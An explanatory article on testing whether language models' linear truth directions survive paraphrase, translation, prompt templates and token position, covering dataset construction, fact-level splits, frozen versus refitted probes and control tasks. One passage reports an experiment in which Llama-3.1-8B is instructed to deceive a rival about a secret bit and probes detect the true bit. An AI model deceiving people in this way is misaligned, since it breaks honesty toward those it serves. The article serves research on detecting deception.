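# Testing whether a language model's truth direction survives changes of wording, language, prompt template, length and token position

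## What a truth direction is and why wording should not change it

A large language model is a program that reads text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It produces many intermediate numbers along the way, and since late 2022 several groups of researchers have reported that these numbers separate true statements from false ones along a line that a very simple calculation can find. That line is the model's truth direction. It interests researchers because models produce false text fluently, and the text alone does not show whether the model represented the right answer internally.

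Researchers find a truth direction by comparing statements labelled true with statements labelled false, but the direction may reflect some other difference between the two groups. One way to check is to change the form of a statement without changing what it asserts, and see whether the reading along the direction stays the same.

### From a sentence to an activation

A language model splits the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector from its current value and the vectors of the tokens before it. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used two models with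 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. If each word is one token and so is the full stop, the Paris sentence has 8 tokens and produces 8 × 32 = 256 activations in such a model.

Most experiments read the activation over a sentence's last token, at a middle or late layer, because that activation can draw on the whole sentence. Information in these models flows only forward, from earlier tokens to later ones, as Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. In a sentence about Paris that begins with "The" and ends with "France", the activation over "The" therefore contains nothing about Paris or France.

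*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives some direct evidence for this choice. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a prompt that placed Toronto in Canada, and on the same prompt with Toronto replaced by Chicago. They then copied activations one at a time from the first run into the second and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Copying had a clear effect at three places: the city name; the statement's final word and the full stop after it; and the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They looked for a truth direction at the second of these places.

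### From activations to a direction

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. It receives no text, only the vector. The linear kind computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as a probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts w and b until p comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. This is ordinary logistic regression.

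The probability p is one half wherever w·h + b = 0, and these points form a flat boundary in activation space. The vector w, which is the truth direction, is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the side with the true statements. A statement's score is the projection of its activation onto w, or how far the activation lies along that direction. The constant b only sets the score above which a statement counts as true.

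Subtracting the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, also gives a direction, with less computation and no iterative fitting. Marks and Tegmark favour this method, and a two-dimensional example shows why. Truth adds y = +1 or y = −1 to the first coordinate, and an unrelated property of the statement adds z to both coordinates, so the activation is (y + z, z). In the difference of the means, z averages out, which leaves (2, 0), the direction along which truth changes the activation. If z varies enough, logistic regression instead finds a multiple of (1, −1), because projecting onto that direction cancels z and separates the two classes completely. That direction classifies better but is 45 degrees away from the truth direction.

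In the larger models that Marks and Tegmark tested, difference of means and logistic regression classified new statements about equally well, but their directions changed the model's answers by different amounts. Marks and Tegmark fitted both directions on statements about cities and their negations, then added each direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements about Spanish words. The difference-of-means direction moved the model 85 percent of the way to the answers it gives for true statements, compared with 33 percent for the logistic direction.

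A single vector may also be too simple a description of how a model represents truth. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained one probe, then a second at right angles to the first, and the second still did better than chance. This suggests that the truth direction is one direction in a larger subspace that carries information about truth.

### How the claim arose

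The claim goes back to December 2022, when Burns, Ye and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They searched for such directions without labels, using mainly the requirement that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a question. Their directions averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers.

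Azaria and Mitchell then trained a classifier on labelled statements about six topics, in a paper from April 2023. They always tested it on a topic left out of training, and its accuracy averaged 71 to 83 percent, depending on the model. The classifier was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, so it did not yield a direction, but they gave a reason to expect one. A text is likely to correct the error after "The sun orbits the Earth" but to move on to other planets after "The Earth orbits the sun". A model that distinguishes true statements from false ones will therefore predict the next words better.

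Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later built a one-layer model in which this happens. They trained it on text where true statements appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and learned to separate true from false linearly only after longer training. This is a plausible origin for a truth direction, but it does not by itself guarantee that every way of phrasing a fact shares the same direction.

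In October 2023, Marks and Tegmark turned the idea into a claim about linear directions, using very plain statements (the Paris sentence follows one of their patterns) and probes trained on one topic that also worked on another. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested how general the finding is. They could largely dismiss the worry that the probe itself creates the separation, because their probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the trained model but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a model with random weights. AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. However, not every model they tried had a consistent truth direction, and the more capable models did better.

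Since then the claim has narrowed further. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports clean separation of true and false statements on factual recall tasks, but worse separation as tasks get harder. A probe trained on one of the harder tasks scored only 0.57 on the next task, while a probe trained on that next task scored 0.82. The first probe failed to carry over to new content. Carrying over to a new form of the same content is a separate test, and in principle an easier one to pass.

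### Why the score should survive a rewording

"The city of Paris is in France" and "France is the country where the city of Paris lies" assert the same thing, so one can't be true while the other is false. If a score depends only on whether the model takes the asserted content to be true, it must be the same for both. The test looks for cases where the score changes but the content doesn't, which show that the score also depends on something else.

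Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make consistency across wordings one of their conditions for saying that a model has anything like a belief. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the reading of "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should not change when the two halves swap places. If the readings differed, it would be hard to say what the model believes. Bao and colleagues likewise expect a truth direction to depend on the meaning of a sentence and not on its syntax.

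We can't expect a statement to keep exactly the same score when it is reworded, because the activation over its last token also encodes which word is there and what is likely to come next. For example, Marks and Tegmark sometimes saw statements ending in "China" form their own cluster, whether or not they were true. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that coherence comes in degrees. A more reasonable prediction is that rewording changes the score little compared with the distance between true and false statements.

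A feature of the text need not follow even this weaker rule. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe might pick up in place of truth, among them "true and contains no negation", "true and in the style of Wikipedia" and "true and commonly believed". On a tidy dataset, all of these coincide with truth. Rewriting the Paris sentence as a text message would reveal whether a probe relies on Wikipedia style, but not whether it relies on common belief, because common belief does not depend on phrasing either. Invariance is therefore necessary for a direction to track truth alone, but a direction that passes the test may still track some other property of the content.

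### What a single dataset leaves open

High accuracy on one dataset is almost no evidence that a truth direction will survive a change of wording, because a dataset usually has only one sentence pattern. In the two-dimensional case above, suppose that z stands for the phrasing. If every statement follows the same pattern, z is constant, and neither way of fitting a direction has data on what happens when z changes. Testing on held-out statements from the same dataset does not help, because they follow the same pattern.

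Two of Marks and Tegmark's datasets show how badly a truth direction can fail when the wording changes. One contains statements of the form "x is larger than y" for 45 numbers, and the other contains "x is smaller than y" for the same numbers. Both include every ordered pair, so each statement in the first has an exact paraphrase in the second: "seventy-two is larger than fifty-one" becomes "fifty-one is smaller than seventy-two". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that probes trained on the first set and tested on the second had an accuracy of 0.07 in Llama-2-13B and 0.55 in Llama-2-70B. A classifier given only the words scored 0.00, presumably because a large first number goes with "true" in one set and with "false" in the other.

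Most of these datasets contain no cue as crude as that, and *How High Is 0.6?* finds that wording alone predicts the label at close to chance on the majority of them. This counts in favour of the truth direction because it removes the simplest explanation for the separation, but nobody has tried the direction on a second pattern. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that a related "honesty direction", in models trained on wrong answers, failed when the wording changed. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording and 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases.

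### Where the prediction stops

Some changes of wording should change the score. "The city of Paris is not in France" differs from the original by one short word and is false, so its score should fall to the false side. Early probes failed at this. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on affirmative statements and applied them to negated scientific facts; accuracy was 0.41 at the model's last layer and 0.37 at two earlier ones, which is worse than guessing. They attributed the failure to the probes. Bao and colleagues instead attribute such failures to the models, because simple probes failed on all six of their topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Their evidence suggests that the model matters, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient threshold because guessing gives 0.5.

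Unlike a change of wording, an added premise can justify a different verdict. If "A treaty last week transferred Paris to Belgium" comes before the Paris sentence, a model that lowers its verdict may be doing the right thing. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can legitimately base its response on anything in the input. A neutral lead-in such as "Consider the following sentence" supplies no evidence about Paris and should leave the score unchanged. "Some people think that" falls between these two cases, and a tester has to decide how to treat such phrases before looking at the results.

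A model may also fail to understand a reworded statement, especially in a language it barely handles but also, to a lesser degree, when the paraphrase is clumsy. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that two models of about seven billion parameters lost 0.06 to 0.10 in accuracy when science questions were paraphrased. These losses were in the models' own answers, with no probe involved, so if a probe's accuracy falls by a similar amount on similar paraphrases, the truth direction may not be the cause. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) distinguishes testing the probe, which means applying an already trained probe to altered statements, from testing how robust the model's knowledge is, which requires training a new probe on the altered statements.

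The labels in these experiments record what is true in the world, while an activation can at best reflect what the model holds to be true. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a generated sentence that places the town of Tiztoutine in Niger, when it is actually in Morocco. If a model has this wrong, a direction that perfectly tracked what the model holds to be true would give "Tiztoutine is in Niger" a high score in every phrasing. Those scores would count as errors because the statement is labeled false. Marks and Tegmark avoid this problem by using only facts that their models very probably know.

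Comparing the scores of two phrasings of a statement doesn't require knowing whether the statement is true. For instance, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, an example Herrmann and Levinstein use, but two ways of saying that it is even should still get the same score.

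## Designing the test: matched statements, splits and measures

The test compares scores across surface forms, so its dataset must cover the same facts in every form, with an even mix of true and false statements in each. Building that dataset takes most of the work. Running a model over it takes little compute. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) computed an eight-billion-parameter model's activations for about 45,000 statements in less than two hours on one graphics card.

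### Choosing facts the model knows

If a model hasn't learned whether a statement is true, its activations contain no truth value for a rewording to change, and the statement only adds noise. To keep such statements out, Marks and Tegmark limited their city dataset to cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and excluded city-states and cities that share a name with another city on the list. Marks, who speaks Spanish, manually removed words with more than one good translation from their dataset of statements about Spanish words.

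A tester can also ask the model about the statements and keep only the facts it answers correctly. A model that guesses will be right about both the true and the false version of a fact one time in four, so a single round lets in many facts it doesn't know. A second round with a different question lowers this to one in sixteen if the guesses are independent. The screening questions should not use any of the surface forms in the test. Otherwise some facts pass by luck in one form, and the other forms look worse even if the model handles all of them equally well.

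Screening can remove facts that the model recognises in some forms but not in others, and those cases matter to the result. It is safer to report results with and without screening, as *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* does for a multiple-choice benchmark.

Statements about invented entities are a useful check because no model can have learned whether they are true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds such statements to its datasets, including 876 in the set on cities, and treats them as neither true nor false for the model. If a sentence that places an invented city in France scores as high as one that places Paris there, the direction is responding to the sentence pattern or to the word "France".

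### A true and a false version in every form

The true and false versions of a fact should differ as little as possible. Swapping one name is enough, as when "The city of Paris is in France" becomes "The city of Paris is in Poland". Inserting "not" is riskier, because a probe can use the word itself to separate true claims from false ones. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn true claims into false ones by several methods, including adding "not" or "no". This makes the false claims more varied, but they probably contain "not" more often than the true ones do. Ying and colleagues warn that their generated claims may contain spurious features.

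The names swapped in to make false statements need balancing too. If many true statements ended in "China" and few false ones did, a probe could do well by reading only the last word. Marks and Tegmark therefore drew each false country with a probability equal to its share of the true statements. A tester can make the balance exact by shuffling the list of countries among the cities until no city is paired with its own country. Each country then appears at the end of as many false statements as true ones.

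The next step is to write the true and false versions of each statement in every surface form. Each form then contains as many true statements as false ones, so detecting the form doesn't help a probe predict the label. Words still need balancing within each form. The "larger than" and "smaller than" statements are half true and half false in each form, but a probe can still predict the label from the size of the first number. For statements that join two claims with "and", Marks and Tegmark made each claim true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so that both claims are true half the time.

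Prompt templates can make the test trivially easy. If the tester reads the activation at the statement's full stop, a template that only adds "Is this true?" at the end can't change the score, because a token's activation doesn't depend on the tokens after it. Either the templates must differ in the text before the statement, or the tester must read a later token.

### Checking the rewrites

A rewrite and its original must each imply the other. "Paris is in Europe" fails as a rewrite of "Paris is in France" because it follows from the original but doesn't imply it. The same change from country to continent turns the false "Paris is in Poland" into "Paris is in Europe", which is true. The dataset then contains a true sentence labeled "false", and a probe that correctly classifies it as true is marked wrong.

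Language models can paraphrase statements in bulk, but a good share of the paraphrases will be unusable. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) generated ten paraphrases of each statement, then removed repetitions and those that changed the meaning, which left about eight on average. Machine translation of short factual sentences seems more dependable. A manual check of 100 translations in the same paper found that they kept the meaning and had hardly any errors. For *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, a native German speaker, checked the German translations of the first 50 statements on each of six topics and their negations, about 600 sentences.

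*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* graded its rewrites in three levels: replacing words, restructuring the sentence, and translating it into another language and back. This grading is worth copying because a probe that depends on particular words should fail at the first level, while one that depends on word order should not fail until the second.

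### The datasets most experiments use

Most experiments start from two collections. Marks and Tegmark's uses one sentence pattern per topic, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" (1,496 statements) and "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" (354 statements). Azaria and Mitchell built the other, True-False, for their 2023 experiments. The sizes below come from *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) and the examples from *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024).

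| Topic | Statements | Share true | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 50% | Oranjestad is a city in Aruba. |
| Companies | 1,200 | 50% | Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States. |
| Animals | 1,008 | 50% | The gazelle has distinctive orange and black stripes and is an apex predator. |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 50% | Silver is used in catalytic converters and some electronic components. |
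| Inventions | 876 | 53% | Narinder Singh Kapany invented the programming language (theoretical). |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 50% | The planet Jupiter has many moons. |

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* describes the True-False dataset as syntactically regular, with little variation in phrasing. Bürger and colleagues took four of their six topics from that dataset, and note that all their topics except scientific facts follow a fixed pattern.

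Because the city statements follow a regular pattern, a short script can produce the missing forms by turning every "The city of X is in Y" into "X is a city in Y" or "Y is the country where the city of X lies". The tester only has to check once that each pattern keeps the original meaning, then check a sample of the output. The scientific facts need to be rewritten individually. Some True-False sentences, such as the one about Kapany, are also oddly written, and a rewrite that fixes their grammar changes more than the wording.

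### Splitting by fact

A realistic test might use 500 facts, each with a true and a false version, in 4 wordings, 3 prompt templates and 2 languages. This gives 500 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 24,000 activations per layer. Each of the 24 surface forms has 1,000 statements, and each fact contributes 48 activations.

All 48 have to go on the same side of the split between training and test data. Suppose the tester trains a linear probe on 400 facts in one form, which gives 800 activations of 4,096 numbers each. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can generally fit 800 activations under any labels, so it can memorise which sentences are true. If the test data included a rewording of a training sentence, its activation would probably lie close to the memorised one, and the probe could classify it correctly and appear invariant without having found a truth direction.

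With 400 facts for training and 100 for testing, the tester can rotate the split five times so that each fact is tested once. Bürger and colleagues use a stricter split that holds out a whole topic. They found that true and false statements about cities stayed linearly separable even after the two main truth-related directions were removed from the activations, which suggests that some features correlate with truth only within a topic. If the tester holds out a topic and changes the form at the same time, either change could cause a failure, so each also needs a separate run.

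The 24,000 activations amount to only 500 independent units, one per fact, because a probe that gets a fact wrong in one form is likely to get it wrong in others. If errors on the same fact have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error of the accuracy is √(1 + 47 × 0.5), or about 5, times the one calculated by treating all 24,000 as independent.

The remedy is to bootstrap over facts. The tester draws 500 facts at random with replacement, includes all 48 activations of a fact each time it is drawn, recomputes the measure, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95 percent of the results is the confidence interval. It covers uncertainty about how the measure would change with other facts of the same kind, but not with templates beyond the three in the plan.

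Small test sets make small differences in AUROC hard to interpret. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* used 106 questions at each of three levels of rewriting. Near chance, an AUROC from a sample of that size has a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.06, depending on how many statements each question supplies. The fall in AUROC from nearly 1 to below 0.6 is far too large to be explained by sampling error, but small differences between the three levels could easily be.

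The layer and token position also need to be chosen using only the training facts. With 100 test facts, choosing the best of 32 layers on the test data could raise a chance-level AUROC to about 0.58 if the layers' errors were independent. The actual inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but choosing on the training facts avoids it altogether.

### Frozen and refitted directions

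The main comparison is between a frozen direction and a refitted direction. To get the frozen direction, the tester fits a probe on one surface form, such as plain English statements. To get the refitted direction, the tester fits a new probe on the training facts in another form. The tester then applies both directions, unchanged, to the same activations from the test facts in that second form and computes an AUROC for each.

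The frozen AUROC measures whether the original direction still works, while the refitted AUROC measures whether any linear probe of this kind can separate true from false in the new form. In the plan above, fitting a probe on each of the 24 forms and testing it on all 24 gives a grid of 576 AUROCs. The 24 on the diagonal are refitted results, and the other 552 are frozen results.

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, but one well below 0.5 means that the direction still separates true statements from false ones, with its sign reversed. At 0.08, for example, the direction scores the false statement higher in about 92% of pairs of one true and one false statement, and reversing its sign would give an AUROC of 0.92.

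Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, recommends reporting frozen and refitted results side by side because the two can differ greatly. In one experiment, a system prompt gives Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit, 0 or 1, and instructs it to deceive a rival who asks for the bit but not an ally. Jayabahu fitted probes for the true bit on conversations with allies only and tested them on conversations with rivals, under 14 variants of the instruction. A single direction, fitted on a fifteenth variant and then frozen, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. Probes refitted for each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, so the refitted results alone would have suggested that some instructions inverted the model's representation of the bit. In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same conversations, although both had classified held-out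 ally conversations perfectly.

This can happen because the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are identical in every ally conversation. The training labels therefore can't determine which of the two a probe learns to read, and a refitted probe may read either. In rival conversations the two are opposites, so it matters which one the probe reads.

Freezing the direction isn't always the better choice. Jayabahu took a direction from the task where the bit was stated and applied it to one where a model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The frozen direction's AUROC fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. The experiments use one artificial game with single-character answers, so these gaps may differ in size for factual statements. In a rewording test, the refitted probe also trains on the form used to evaluate it, unlike Jayabahu's refitted probes.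 But the ambiguity remains whenever another property matches truth throughout the training data.

### How a frozen direction weakens or reverses

An activation of only two numbers is enough to show what happens. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 in one surface form and −1 in another. Suppose the activation is

(a·t, b·t·s)

The first number depends only on truth, while the second also depends on truth but changes sign when the form changes. Bürger and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to real activations, with negation as the change of form and an added average for each topic. The direction for the second number had an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest a candidate for such a feature, the close association between words like "Beijing" and "China", which correlates with truth in affirmative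 sentences and with falsehood in negated ones.

If the training data contain only the form s = +1, true statements lie at (a, b) and false ones at (−a, −b), so the difference of the means points along (a, b). A true statement then scores a² + b² on this form, but only a² − b² on the other, where its activation is (a, −b). Fitting on both forms together averages out the second number and leaves the direction (a, 0). The AUROCs below assume normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 in each number, and enough data to find each direction exactly.

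| | a = 2, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a true statement, training form | 5 | 5 |
| Score of a true statement, other form | 3 | −3 |
| AUROC on the training form | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Frozen AUROC on the other form | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Refitted AUROC on the other form | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AUROC of the direction (a, 0), either form | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The two columns are identical on the training form, so no amount of held-out data in that form would show that one direction will weaken and the other will reverse in the other form. The direction (a, 0) gives the same reading in both forms because it ignores the second number. This loses little separation when b is small and a great deal when most of the separation came from b.

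### Score changes and thresholds

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it. Suppose true statements score 3 and false ones −3 in form A, and form B adds 8 to every score, which makes them 11 and 5. The AUROC is 1 within each form. It drops to 0.75 when the forms are pooled, because true statements in form A score 3 and false ones in form B score 5, which puts one of the four pairings of a true and a false score in the wrong order. A classifier with its threshold at 0 labels every statement in form B true and gets 50 percent right.

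Real activations behave a little like this. Bürger and colleagues found that affirmative and negated statements separate well along the same direction but need slightly different thresholds. Subtracting each form's average score removes such a shift, but requires a batch of statements in that form with a reasonable mix of true and false. A monitor that receives a single sentence in an unfamiliar form has no such batch. Accuracy at the frozen threshold is therefore worth reporting separately, alongside the pooled AUROC and the AUROC within each form.

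To calculate the score change per fact, the tester subtracts each statement's score in form A from its score in form B, then divides by the gap between the average true and average false scores in form A. In the example, every statement changes by 8/6, or 1.33 gaps. The average change measures how far the whole form has moved, and the spread around that average measures how unevenly rewording affects individual facts. If the average is large and the spread is tiny, the tester needs a new threshold. If the average is near zero and the spread is large, some facts have moved towards "true" and others towards "false", and no threshold can correct for that.

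Dividing by the gap matters because a stable score isn't necessarily a good one. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured how much a model's confidence changed between two phrasings of 1,500 facts. Confidence estimated from 16 sampled answers changed by 0.163 on average. Scores from methods that used the model's self-reported confidence changed by as little as 0.025, but only because nearly all of them were close to certainty. On a separate set of questions, these methods distinguished right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.60, compared with 0.83 for sampling.

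### Comparing the directions themselves

The cosine between two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the two-number example, the frozen direction (2, 1) and the refitted direction (2, −1) have a cosine of 0.6, while (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6.

To interpret the cosine between two truth directions, a tester needs a lower and an upper baseline. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero 95 percent of the time, so a cosine of 0.2 is far from chance even though it looks small. For the upper baseline, the tester can fit two directions on separate halves of the training facts, with both halves written in the same form. Their cosine is the most we can expect between different forms with that much data.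 Published values vary a lot. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* reports cosines of 0.78 between the directions for cities and elements and 0.88 between those for animals and inventions, after adding a prompt to the statements. Ying and colleagues found values near zero for most of their pairs.

A low cosine can be misleading because activations vary along only a few directions. In the 70-billion-parameter model that Ying and colleagues studied, each activation has 8,192 numbers, but the data effectively varied in fewer than 200 dimensions. Two probes may disagree completely about the remaining dimensions without this affecting any score. Their solution is to weight the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

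cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the scores that the two directions give to the test statements, so a tester can compute it without forming the matrix. For example, the directions w₁ = (1, 3) and w₂ = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the first activation coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 0.001, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is 0.98 and the two probes rank statements almost identically.

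Across pairs of datasets, Ying and colleagues found that the weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variance in the AUROC of a probe trained on one dataset and tested on the other, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, the weighted cosine explained at least 95.7 percent of the variance, while the ordinary cosine explained between 1.2 and 55.3 percent.

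These numbers are less remarkable than they look. If a refitted direction separates true from false almost perfectly, any direction whose scores correlate strongly with it must separate them well too. Computing the weighted cosine also requires fitting a direction on labelled data in the new form, and anyone with such data can measure the frozen AUROC directly. The datasets also differed in the type of truth, such as definitions, facts about the world and fiction, rather than in the wording of the same facts. The weighted cosine is most useful when the ordinary cosine looks low, because a high weighted cosine means that the two directions are still the same for practical purposes.

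### Why a transfer fails

When the frozen AUROC drops, the refitted AUROC shows how much of the drop is due to the direction. Suppose a probe scores 0.98 on its own form and 0.60 on a new one, and a probe refitted on the new form scores 0.80. Refitting recovers 0.20 of the 0.38 that the frozen direction lost. It doesn't recover the other 0.18, at least at that token and layer and with that amount of training data. Four explanations are possible, and more than one can apply.

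| Explanation | Refitted AUROC, same token and layer | Measure that decides |
|---|---|---|
| The probe read a surface feature | High | A direction fitted on several forms works on a form left out of training |
| The model's truth feature depends on form | High | That direction fails on the form left out |
| The model no longer recognises the fact | Low | The model's own answers in the new form are near chance, and refitting fails at every token and layer |
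| The information moved | Low | Refitting succeeds at another token or layer |

A high refitted AUROC doesn't establish whether all the forms share a truth feature, and neither does fitting one direction on two forms together and testing it on those same two. A model might record truth in a separate place for each form, with activations (t, 0, 0) in form A, (0, t, 0) in form B and (0, 0, t) in form C. A probe trained on A and B finds (1, 1, 0), which works perfectly on both even though they share no truth feature, but gives every statement in form C a score of 0. Testing on a form left out of training therefore matters more than adding forms to the training data. Ying and colleagues found a joint direction that works across all their domains, but they allow that it may be such a combination of narrower directions.

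If the joint direction works on form C, the model represents something that the forms share, and the original probe either missed it or mixed it with something else. Further controls, such as a classifier given only the words, are needed to determine what the original probe detected.

A low refitted AUROC is harder to interpret because it may reflect the model or the measurement. Matta and colleagues similarly note that inconsistencies in confidence can come from the model's beliefs or from the method used to estimate them. The model's own answers can help distinguish the two explanations. If the model can no longer correctly classify the reworded statement as true or false, and no probe at any token or layer does better than chance, it has most likely failed to recognise the fact. If it still answers correctly, the information must be available somewhere, perhaps at a token or layer the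 tester hasn't probed, or in a form a linear probe can't use.

The token position and layer where information appears can vary with the input. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model they studied, gathers information about the whole statement at the final punctuation for sentences about cities but not for sentences about Spanish words. In Jayabahu's experiments with Gemma-2-9B, probes could by layer 4 read a bit stated in the prompt. When the model had to infer the bit, the probes stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers. A rewrite that takes more processing to understand could plausibly cause a similar delay, and a tester who reads only one early layer would mistake that delay for a loss of information.

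Counting tokens from the end of a prompt can make the truth signal appear to move when it hasn't. Jayabahu points out that the text marking the start of the assistant's turn takes several tokens in Llama's chat format and fewer in Gemma's, so the third token from the end is a different kind of token in each. Defining the position by its role, for example "the full stop that ends the statement", avoids this problem and still works when the template, language or length changes.

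## Random labels and control tasks

A probe's accuracy depends partly on what the activations contain and partly on what the probe can learn on its own. Random labels help separate the two. If a tester assigns labels by coin flip after the model is trained, the model can't have learned them, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them.

### Why training accuracy means little

Suppose a tester writes one true and one false statement about each of 558 cities and records an activation of 4,096 numbers for each statement. A linear probe with weights w and bias b fits all 1,116 statements if w·h + b equals +1 for the activation h of every statement labelled true and −1 for every statement labelled false. This gives 1,116 equations with 4,097 unknowns. They have a solution for any set of labels if the activations are in general position, meaning roughly that none is an exact weighted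 sum of the others. The probe can therefore reach 100 percent accuracy on its training data whether the labels are correct or random.

The coin-flip probe's expected accuracy on new statements is 50 percent, because its random training labels carry no information about them. With 280 held-out statements, a single run will usually score between 44 and 56 percent.

Adding data only slowly reduces a probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels. With 8,194 activations in general position, a linear probe of this size can still fit exactly half of all possible labellings, and the largest topic in the standard collections has only about 1,500 statements. Real activations vary strongly along only a few hundred directions, so fitting random labels requires large weights on directions along which the activations hardly vary. A penalty on large weights can prevent this. A regularised probe may score below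 100 percent on random labels, but its training accuracy is still not evidence of a truth direction.

### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a random task on which a probe can do well even on held-out data. They studied part-of-speech tagging, where a probe reads the vector over each word and predicts one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". The vectors came from ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their procedure has five steps:

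1. List the word types in the corpus. "The" is one type, however often it occurs.
2. Draw a random tag for each type, with common tags drawn more often, so that the tags stay about as frequent as in the real task.
3. Give every occurrence of a word the tag of its type. If "run" draws "adjective", it is an adjective in every sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same vectors, with the random tags as labels, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
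5. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

To do well on the control task, a probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise the tag randomly assigned to that word. Memorising helps on the held-out sentences because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. For the other words, the probe can only guess.

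| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted weights | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear and multilayer probes do equally well on the real task, but the multilayer probes also learned over 92 percent of the random tags, so their accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe still memorised a lot of noise, learning 71.2 percent of the random tags. Shrinking the hidden layer raised selectivity and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not help consistently.

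Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the best possible solver of a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most frequent tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language, and would always use the most accurate probe available.

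This objection is weaker for truth probes, because a tester wants to know what the model represents, and a lookup table of true sentences could classify "Paris is in France" without using the model. If the tester splits the data so that no fact appears in both the training and test sets, such a table is useless on the test set. For truth probes, random labels are therefore more useful for checking that the split works than for choosing between kinds of probe.

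### Shuffling labels one example at a time

Many papers cite Hewitt and Liang but run a simpler control that shuffles the real labels among the examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) does this for a three-class probe. Across 13 models, the probe's average accuracy was 0.332 with shuffled labels, almost exactly chance, and 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels.

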